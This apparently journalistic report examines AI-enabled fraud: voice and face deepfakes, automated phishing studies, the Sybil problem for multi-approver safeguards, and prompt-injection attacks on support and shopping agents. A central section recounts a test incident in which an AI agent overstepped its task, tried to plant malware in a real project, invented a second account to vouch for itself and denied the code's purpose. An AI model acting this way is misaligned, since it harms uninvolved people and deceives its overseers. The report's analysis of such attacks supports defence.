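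AI voices may be even harder to recognize in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 people classify 16 clips of scam scripts, half read by humans and half by AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They listened for pauses and filler words, but the researchers had put the same ones in both the human and AI clips. The AI voices were generic, so the study tested only whether they could pass as human, not whether they could pass as a particular person.

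### Faces and documents

A remote face check usually compares the applicant's face with the photograph on her document and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, for example by prompting her to turn her head. The second check is called liveness detection. A generated video can pass the comparison because it shows the right face. It can also pass liveness detection if the face moves naturally and an attacker feeds the video to the software in place of the camera's picture. Checking the face more closely may not help then, because the problem is where the video came from.

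Human viewers offer limited protection. In the earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues reviewed, people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated head shots from real ones. Their accuracy on video was slightly better than chance for clips of people talking and at least 80% for political speeches. Viewers already know how famous politicians look and speak, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well a bank employee would judge an applicant they had never seen before. AARP, the US organisation for older people, cites a 2025 British study in which participants identified AI-generated images and voice clones 51% of the time.

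Criminals already use face-swapping in live video calls. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations, many of them trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia. In the 34 interviews about AI, held from mid-2024, interviewees described short "verification" video calls with a swapped face as routine. These calls mostly support an invented persona. The victim has seen photographs of the supposed lover but has never met the person in them, so the fake only has to match the photographs.

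Some live fakes still have visible flaws. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements did not fully match the speech.

Identity documents are also vulnerable because they were designed to be inspected by hand. An official can tilt a licence to see its hologram or feel the raised print, but much of this is lost in a photograph. Remote software has to rely on what remains, such as the layout, the typeface, the match between barcode and printed text, and the face, which an image generator can imitate.

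Checking an ID's details against an official record is a stronger test than inspecting an image of the ID, because a better fake doesn't change the record. But a forger can put a new face on a real person's stolen details. The name, date of birth and licence number will then match the record, and only a comparison with the photograph on file would expose the fraud.

More than 130 experts from banks, technology companies and government spent 18 months on two papers about AI-powered identity fraud, according to CFOtech's *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (2026). They listed ten main kinds of attack, including deepfakes and synthetic identities (which mix real and invented data). The list is based on expert judgement and does not measure how often forged documents get through.

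### From a convincing fake to an autonomous impersonation

Besides making the fake, an impersonator has to find out whom the victim trusts, contact them, answer their questions, change the story when they hesitate, and collect the money.

People seem to have carried out most of the best-known deepfake fraud themselves. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. The case shows that a fake meeting can persuade an employee to send a large sum, but it doesn't show that an AI agent can run such a meeting.

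Researchers have also automated the work of tailoring phishing emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with the email addresses of 7,741 people at a university that had agreed to the test. For some of them, software searched the web, wrote a short profile and composed an email to suit the recipient. About 10% of these recipients clicked on the link, compared with about 4% of those who received generic phishing emails, whether written by a person or a model. Emails that researchers tailored by hand had the highest click rate, 24%, but only 99 people received them.

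The software could get more clicks than the researchers in the same amount of time, even though its emails were less effective individually. The researchers spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails by hand, which produced 24 clicks. The software took about 45 seconds and three cents per email on a single graphics processor. In 12 hours it could write about 960 emails, which would bring about 96 clicks at its 10% click rate. The university had warned its staff about phishing, and the researchers used fairly small models, so a criminal with better models might get more clicks. The test bypassed the university's spam filter, but the filter would have made little difference, since it flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

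A smaller experiment found no human advantage. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that 54% of people clicked in both the group that received emails from human experts and the group that received fully automated ones, compared with 12% in a control group. The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so it could have missed a real difference. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written targeted emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails and slightly less suspicious than harmless ones.

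In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam phone call. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. But nobody talked with the caller or lost any money, so the experiment measured how persuasive an opening pitch was, not whether an agent could keep a doubtful victim on the line.

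The same study estimated that a scammer who paid callers US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while one who used any of three AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would cost about $16,000, and even with the most profitable voice, the scammer would need 226 days of continuous calling to earn that back. Many real scam operations pay their workers far less than US wages, which would narrow the gap between human callers and AI.

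Agents can also carry out the steps that follow the conversation. Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice-enabled AI agents?* describes a 2024 experiment in which voice agents attempted common scams on real websites, including a transfer at Bank of America. They succeeded 36% of the time overall, with rates for individual scams ranging from 20% to 60%. Success meant completing the steps, so the result is better evidence of technical competence than of persuasiveness.

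Gressel and colleagues tested persuasion over a longer period. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with an AI agent and a person, believing that both were human. The agent remembered earlier conversations and started new ones. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

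This comparison probably makes the agent look better than it would against real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The agent and the human partners also recommended different apps. However, the volunteers reported more trust in the agent and sent it most of their messages. The agent ran on models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

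The agent in that study played a stranger, so it could invent a past. An agent that poses as someone's brother has to know what the brother knows, and a question about last Christmas could expose it. Public information helps with a job title or a recent conference, but less with family memories. None of these experiments tested an agent that researched a target, imitated someone the target knew, held a live conversation and adapted until the target sent money.

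The scam workers' accounts suggest that criminals had not combined all the parts either. All 34 people interviewed about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that agents ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and managers had their most skilled staff handle the final stage, taking the victim's money. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's misuse reports, where criminals mostly added AI to older methods. The interviews ended in 2025, and the cost comparison may have changed since.

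### How much of the loss comes from AI?

For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* puts all reported cybercrime losses for the year above $20 billion, so about 4% of losses had a reported link to AI. The table combines the FBI's figures with the amount for investment scams from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

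| Type of fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | Total loss | Loss linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| All complaints | over $20 billion | $893 million | about 4% |

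Investment scams make up about 70% of the AI-linked losses and often involve no one the victim knows. Scams that imitate a loved one in distress, where a cloned voice matters most, accounted for just over $5 million. One more fraud as large as the one against Arup would have nearly doubled the figure for business email fraud, so a single case could change these shares a lot.

Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, thinks the $893 million is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and reported it. Someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. But listeners in the experiments often called real voices fake, so some victims probably blame AI for a human caller, which would inflate the figure. A link to AI also does not mean AI caused the loss. A scammer who used a chatbot to correct his grammar might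 have got the money anyway.

Larger estimates aren't necessarily based on more evidence. The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, because it allows for unreported cases. The federation therefore appears to have scaled up the FBI's AI complaints without separate evidence of AI use.

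Totals from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, are less useful because its announcement doesn't give the share of losses that involved AI. The agency recorded $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025 and about $16 billion in losses to all fraud (FTC, 2026). Many of the imposter scams required only a text message with a bank's name on it.

In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), which reports the banking trade body's annual figures. Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes much of the growth in fraud to AI but gives no amount. Voice cloning alone doesn't easily explain the increase, because losses to impersonation fell 12% while investment fraud rose 40% and romance fraud 23%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate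 victims*. AI may have helped with the scams that grew, and better bank controls may have reduced impersonation losses, but the totals aren't enough to confirm either.

### Surveys from companies that sell protection

Companies that sell fraud protection publish much higher figures. In a survey of 1,614 US adults for Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, 29.7% said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year (*AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, 2026). That would be roughly 80 million adults nationwide. But respondents had to decide for themselves whether a voice was fake, which people in controlled experiments often get wrong. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many people suspect they have heard a deepfake than of how many actually have.

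*1 in 4 Americans Hit by AI Deepfake Voice Scams in 2026* (Leo, 2026), a page for the scam-checking service ScamVerify, puts AI-enabled fraud losses at $12.5 billion in 2025, 14 times the FBI's AI figure. The FTC recorded exactly the same amount for fraud of every kind in 2024, according to Hoodline's *Scam Surge Soaks Americans for $15.9 Billion as Feds Sound Alarm* (2026). The match may be a coincidence, but more likely someone relabelled the FTC's total as AI fraud. Leo also describes the Arup video meeting as a voice call.

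A survey claim that autonomous agents have attacked most banks would need even closer checking. Readers would need to know whether the respondents had examined the attacks or were executives giving a general impression, and what they counted as an agent. A fixed script, a person copying replies from a chatbot and an agent choosing its own next step can all send a bank the same requests. Many banks can't tell whether even a customer's agent is following orders, and they know far less about a criminal's software. Unless the survey describes the evidence behind each answer, such as records recovered from the attacker's computer, its percentage mainly measures what bank staff believe.

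### Checks that do not depend on likeness

Cloning has weakened voice comparisons like the one the New York Fed used after the Bangladesh Bank theft. Calling a number already on file remains useful even if defenders can't recognise a fake, because a thief who can copy an official's voice still doesn't receive the official's calls. Such a call could have exposed the Arup fraud if the employee had rung the finance chief on a number from the company directory before paying.

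Thieves can get around a callback by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to their own phone, which is known as a SIM swap. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million, down from $49 million in 2023. On these figures, SIM swaps are a much smaller problem than the one callbacks address. The main drawback of callbacks is the delay they cause.

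Device-bound keys avoid the delay. A passkey, for instance, can keep a secret on the customer's phone and use it to prove her login, so a copy of her face or voice can't replace it. CFOtech reports that the bank experts' papers recommend passkeys and digital driving licences. But a customer who loses her phone has to replace the key, and if the bank then identifies her by a selfie, an impostor could again use a copy of her face.

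Banks can also check the payment instead of the person. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon lost more than $6 million to a business email fraud. The receiving account was already frozen because of another FBI case, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the money without anyone having to judge whether the original email was a convincing imitation. Across 3,900 such cases in 2025, the FBI's recovery team helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal.

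All these measures work better against someone posing as the customer than against someone posing as the bank. According to the FTC, some of the most costly impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. The victim then logs in with her own phone, key and face, and passes every identity check because she is the customer. The bank can still question an unusual payment, but the simplest defence is for the customer to hang up and call the number printed on her card.

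## What happens when one agent plays several parties?

Many safeguards require several people to agree, so an impersonator who copies one of them perfectly still has to get past the others. Under dual control, two employees must approve a large payment. A landlord may ask for two references, and a shopper may trust a product because hundreds of strangers reviewed it. Some cryptocurrency wallets release money only when, say, three of five keyholders sign, which is called multi-signature approval. All these safeguards rest on the assumption that each name, login or key belongs to a different person who decided independently.

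A count of the people who confirm a claim can be too high because one party is using several names. An accurate count can still mislead if separate people copied the same mistake. AI agents make both problems more likely.

### Why strangers can't count one another

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur worked out when a group of strangers can stop one party from posing as many. He considered computers that know one another only through messages on a network. Such a computer can accept a new identity either by testing it directly or by letting identities it has already accepted vouch for it.

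A direct test requires each identity to do substantial work, such as solving a puzzle that the weakest honest computer can only just finish in time. Ten identities therefore require ten times as much work, but Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of that weakest computer can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants, because the same machine can take each test in turn.

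Vouching doesn't stop an attacker from creating many identities. Suppose a network admits anyone whom three accepted identities recommend. Once an attacker controls three accepted identities, the attacker can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Those assumptions are that everyone has roughly equal resources and that the participants coordinate to test all the identities at once.

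Douceur was writing about computers, but people have long relied unknowingly on a similar test. A conversation takes up most of a person's attention. A tenant who invents two referees needs a friend to play one of them, or has to answer both calls in different voices, and a landlord who rang both numbers at the same time could catch him out. An AI agent can answer both calls at once. Its operator needs only a little more computing time for each extra persona, rather than an accomplice who must be paid and keep quiet, so replies under several names are now weaker evidence that several people exist.

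A trusted issuer of identities changes Douceur's result. If a passport office gives each person only one passport, and a service accepts each passport only once, the service can count people by counting passports. An organisation can fill this role without seeing itself as an issuer of identities. Douceur pointed out that some networks identify computers by their internet addresses, and so rely on the organisations that hand out the addresses.

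This protection depends, however, on how hard it is to get a false credential from an issuer. If each one costs $500, an attacker who needs three to steal $1 million spends only $1,500. An issuer also can't control what holders do with their credentials afterwards. Two real employees may both let the same agent use their genuine logins, and cryptographic proofs that the employees are distinct people would not reveal this.

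### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts 2% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same bad request only 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%), so requiring both approvals lets through one-fiftieth as many bad requests as requiring one.

Mistakes are rarely independent. Statisticians measure the link between them with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If each approver errs with probability p, the chance that both err on the same request is

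p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the rate at which both approvers would accept a bad request if their errors were independent. The second term is the excess over that rate. It follows from the definition of correlation, which divides the excess by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event. With p at 2% and ρ at 0.5, the formula gives 0.0004 + 0.0098, or about 1%, which is some 25 times the independent rate. Once the first approver has accepted a bad request, the second accepts it 51% of the time instead of 2%.

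| Relationship between the two approvers | Bad requests that both accept, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 24 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 102 |
| Identical mistakes | 200 |
| One agent controls one approver | 200 |
| One agent controls both approvers | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.02 between the two approvers' errors, which few managers would notice, doubles the chance that both approve a fraudulent payment, compared with independent errors. If an agent controls one approver, for instance through a stolen login, that approval is certain. Every payment still has two signatures, but the company's only protection is the honest approver, who approves 2% of fraudulent payments.

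A bank could not detect a correlation from the approvers' individual records, because each approver would still miss 2% of false requests. It would have to plant false requests and count how often both approvers miss the same one. With 500 planted requests, it should expect about five joint misses if the correlation is 0.5, and probably none if the approvers are independent.

The same formula applies to two honest people who consult the same AI model. Suppose the model, like each approver, clears 2% of bad requests by mistake. Each approver copies the model's verdict on a random half of the requests and judges the rest alone. Both copy the model on a quarter of the requests, and there they both clear 2% of the bad ones. On the other three quarters, they both clear 0.04%. The average is 0.53%, about 13 times the rate if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

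Adding approvers doesn't help much if they also tend to copy the model's advice. A third person who copies it half the time would cut the rate from 0.53% to 0.27%, while an independent third person would cut it to about 0.01%. A second approver adds more protection if she decides before seeing the model's advice, or if she is given information that the first approver did not use.

These figures treat bad requests as a random sample, so they overstate how reliable the approvers are. A fraudster who finds a request that the model approves can send more like it. The model may wrongly approve nearly all of those requests, and every approver that copies its decisions will make the same errors.

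### An agent that vouched for itself

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found one agent playing several people. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what some of the agents did outside the simulation.

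The most serious case involved an agent running Mythos 5, a model that the US company Anthropic sells to a restricted group of customers for cybersecurity work. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found software developers who had nothing to do with it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent wrongly concluded that infecting one developer's software would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

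The software was an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and review changes to it. Anyone can propose a change, but the project's maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the maintainer, created false identities and proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

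Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the project, publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and altered its earlier work to make it look harmless. It then used a second account to pose as an ordinary user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. It also used the first account to thank the second.

According to SC Media, Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his conclusion after replies from both accounts. He resolved the doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with help from Claude, the family of models to which Mythos 5 belongs. A related model could have repeated the agent's claims, but Demir also had independent evidence from how the code behaved. The maintainer refused the change.

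UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted task, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks. The Hacker News also warns against comparing the two models by their counts of 17 and 2, because AISI did not establish that it had tested them under matching conditions. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close and that preventing harm in those cases depended on human vigilance.

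In the same incident, several agents also acted through one identity. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used those accounts and materials. This sharing makes it harder to audit the agents as well as to count them, because an account's history no longer describes the conduct of a single actor. An investigator who traced one message to a particular agent could not assume that the same agent wrote the next message from that account.

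### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public can't obtain the models in that configuration. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI notes that some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

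Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, gave more weight to the fact that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised actions when these looked useful, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's point explains the malware better than the second account, because AISI asked for hacking but nobody asked the agent to invent a reviewer. It apparently did so because a real reviewer was blocking it.

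The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. In its written reasoning, it sometimes treated the developers as characters in the exercise, and AISI's first report called the evidence mixed. If the agent really believed the maintainer was simulated, we would learn less from the incident about how it treats real people.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in follow-up experiments. The AISI researchers took the agent's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 trials. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered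 that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 trials.

A simple mistake about the maintainer would probably have disappeared as the evidence mounted. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the task to continue. For example, the model cited a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks is responsible, though they had no access to the training data. They also caution that they relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify.

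Several models behaved this way. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, but it created a false identity in 54 of 200 trials. It might have gone further if it had not often run out of working memory.

Newer Anthropic models did much better, with rates of 1% or less. This may reflect improved alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. The models may also have suspected a test, because they noted far more often that they might be in an alignment test. The GPT-6 Astra figure is also uncertain because the model stated in its reasoning in 89% of trials that the results it was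 seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The nearest case involved a single identity. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He did not know at the time who was operating the agent.

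AISI promised an outside review of its incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has been sharing the transcripts with it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. The two investigations available so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, and the two teams discussed their findings as they worked. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. There is little reason to suspect bias, since AISI's conclusions are unflattering to Anthropic, but by the arithmetic above the two investigations do not count as independent opinions.

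### From a code review to a bank payment

An agent could not get a $10 million transfer approved by inventing a second manager. The agent could invent a reviewer on GitHub because anyone can open an account there. A bank, which is the trusted issuer in Douceur's terms, gives approvers' logins only to employees whose identities it has checked, and its payment software accepts approvals only from those logins.

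The invented reviewer also could only influence the maintainer, who alone could accept the code. To satisfy a two-approver rule, an agent would have to take over a real approver's login, persuade both approvers, or already work for one of them. According to SC Media, the agent in AISI's test sent deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads, to the maintainer and another developer, trying to steal GitHub credentials that would let it accept the code itself. The attempt failed, but the test did not involve a bank and does not measure how often an agent would succeed against one.

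The pressure on a real person's judgement carries over much better. Demir had the right answer and began to doubt it because two accounts disagreed with him. This is one person's recollection, but an approver who hesitates over an invoice could easily be in the same position. The supplier's accountant writes to confirm the new bank details, a lawyer calls about the deadline, and a colleague at the supplier apologises for the confusion. If one agent is behind all three, the approver has heard from only one party. The employee at Arup who paid fraudsters after a video call faced several false colleagues at once, so the method has worked on company staff even with people doing the preparation. An agent could make it cheaper, and could invent another colleague whenever the victim raised a new doubt.

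Banks and companies are most exposed when they take the word of outsiders they have not enrolled. A lender may ring a borrower's employer and two trade references, and a bank opening an account for a new company may deal with its directors, accountant and largest customer only by email. The applicant often supplies the contact details for these people. This resembles the situation on GitHub and the one Douceur described. Mass applications for public benefits raise the same problem on a larger scale. The most useful response is to get at least one confirmation from a source the applicant did not choose, such as a company register or a phone number the bank found independently.

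Banks are worse off than open-source projects in two respects. The discussion on GitHub was public, and the person who raised the alarm was an outsider who had no duty to check. A payment request waits in a private queue that only the designated approvers can see, so if both of them are wrong, no outsider will correct them. Demir's decisive step was to run the suspicious code safely and watch what it did. A bank can't easily do the same, because it can't make a trial payment to find out whether the recipient is a thief.

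Dual control within a bank or company is more likely to weaken because employees delegate their approvals to AI than because someone invents fake employees. Suppose a finance manager and a director each ask their company's AI assistant to clear their routine approvals. The bank receives two valid approvals from two real people's accounts, but the same software made both decisions. Nobody has deceived anyone, but a single prompt injection in an invoice could now obtain both approvals.

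A bank could guard against this by refusing to count two approvals from the same agent as separate. Signed mandates would help, because the Agent Payments Protocol ties each one to a particular agent's key. If the keys matched, the bank would know that both approvals came from one agent. But two agents with different keys may run on the same model or act for the same operator, and their signatures would look independent.

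## Can the software that does the checking be deceived?

An AI agent that approves invoices has to read them, so the sender's words reach software that can make payments. Support assistants that help people recover lost accounts and language models that review loan documents are in a similar position. An impostor may be able to write text that leads such software to approve a payment, an account recovery or a loan document, without needing a convincing face or voice.

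### The confused deputy

Programmers knew about this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a company directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there.

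Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics with the company's permission and debugging notes with the customer's, but it could not tell the operating system which permission it was using. This made it a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its legitimate powers could induce it to use them. No single line of code was at fault. The code that wrote the notes worked correctly until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission, and someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to foresee the problem.

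Hardy's remedy was the capability, a digital token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, so the compiler could not write to it on the customer's behalf.

Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that nobody can fully repair it. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to send their own command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. They can't do this with a language model, because it reads instructions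 and data as one text. Developers can label the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

In one of David C's examples, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. A bank that uses a model to review payslips or company accounts could be deceived in the same way. Filters that look for suspicious phrases offer little protection, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. David C advises designers to assume that anyone whose text reaches the model could use every tool the model controls. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

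### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta released an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that it said would resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords itself. Previously, recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

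On 31 May, word spread on Telegram that the assistant would also do this for thieves. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes a video in which a hacker, using a false location, asked the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, and when the hacker gave the code back, it showed a button for choosing a new password. TechCrunch confirmed that the code had reached the hacker's mailbox. The code therefore verified control of the new mailbox but not ownership of the Instagram account.

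The hackers said they had taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Press reports also listed the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora, the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member and the Obama White House. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

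According to Meta's official notice, listed in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The notice dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so thieves may have had more than six weeks before Meta noticed. Meta explained the cause in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. It said the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" meant the system did not verify that the requester's email address matched the one on the account.

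Reporters mostly wrote that hackers had tricked a chatbot, but Meta blamed ordinary code. Meta's explanation fits the video better, because the hacker made a plain request without hidden instructions or an elaborate story. The assistant had the power to reset the password, which the hacker lacked, and no code on that path checked whose account it was. The Tymshare customer had likewise supplied only a name, which the compiler acted on with its own authority. A more suspicious model might have turned some hackers away, but a thief can ask for help in the same words as a locked-out owner.

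Reports conflicted over whether two-factor authentication stopped the hackers. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said the hackers had bypassed it entirely. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on every account that used it. The reports seem to describe different steps of the attack. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request password resets even on protected accounts. Meta wrote in its letter that after a reset, the intruder could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

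Two-factor authentication therefore did not stop the reset, but it kept the intruder out of the account. The hackers' statement is good evidence for this, since they had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so its total of 20,225 hacked accounts is not evidence either way.

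A fixed rule to send nothing when the address in the request differs from the address on the account would have prevented these takeovers. Meta said it would add this check before bringing the tool back, and that it had disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attack. Some users reported losing their accounts two days later, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. But people selling stolen accounts had an interest in saying so, and the later victims may have lost their accounts in some other way.

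### Tests on shopping agents

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether text can mislead agents that use AP2, the protocol that records a shopper's permission in signed mandates. They built a shopping system of four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. They then hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and it did so in ten out of ten trials. In six of these, the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences.

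In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to persuade the system to reveal other customers' details. The system exposed another account's data twice and partly attempted to do so three more times. The signatures remained valid throughout because both attacks worked before anyone signed.

The experiment was so small that two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues used one model, one shopping request and invented customer data, and they tested no defence. They measured which product came first in the list, but a shopper who looked at the basket could still have refused that product.

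In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) published a larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran AP2's sample software unmodified and let a dishonest merchant write the product descriptions. Three attacks had high success rates on the inexpensive Gemini models that the software uses by default or is due to move to.

| What the merchant's text did | Attempts | Success rate |
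|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| Told the agent to change the basket, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 50 | 56% |
| Falsely stated that the cheaper product was unavailable or had been replaced by a dearer one | 90 | 73% |

Louck and colleagues had refined the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve against an undefended agent, not how often ordinary listings mislead agents.

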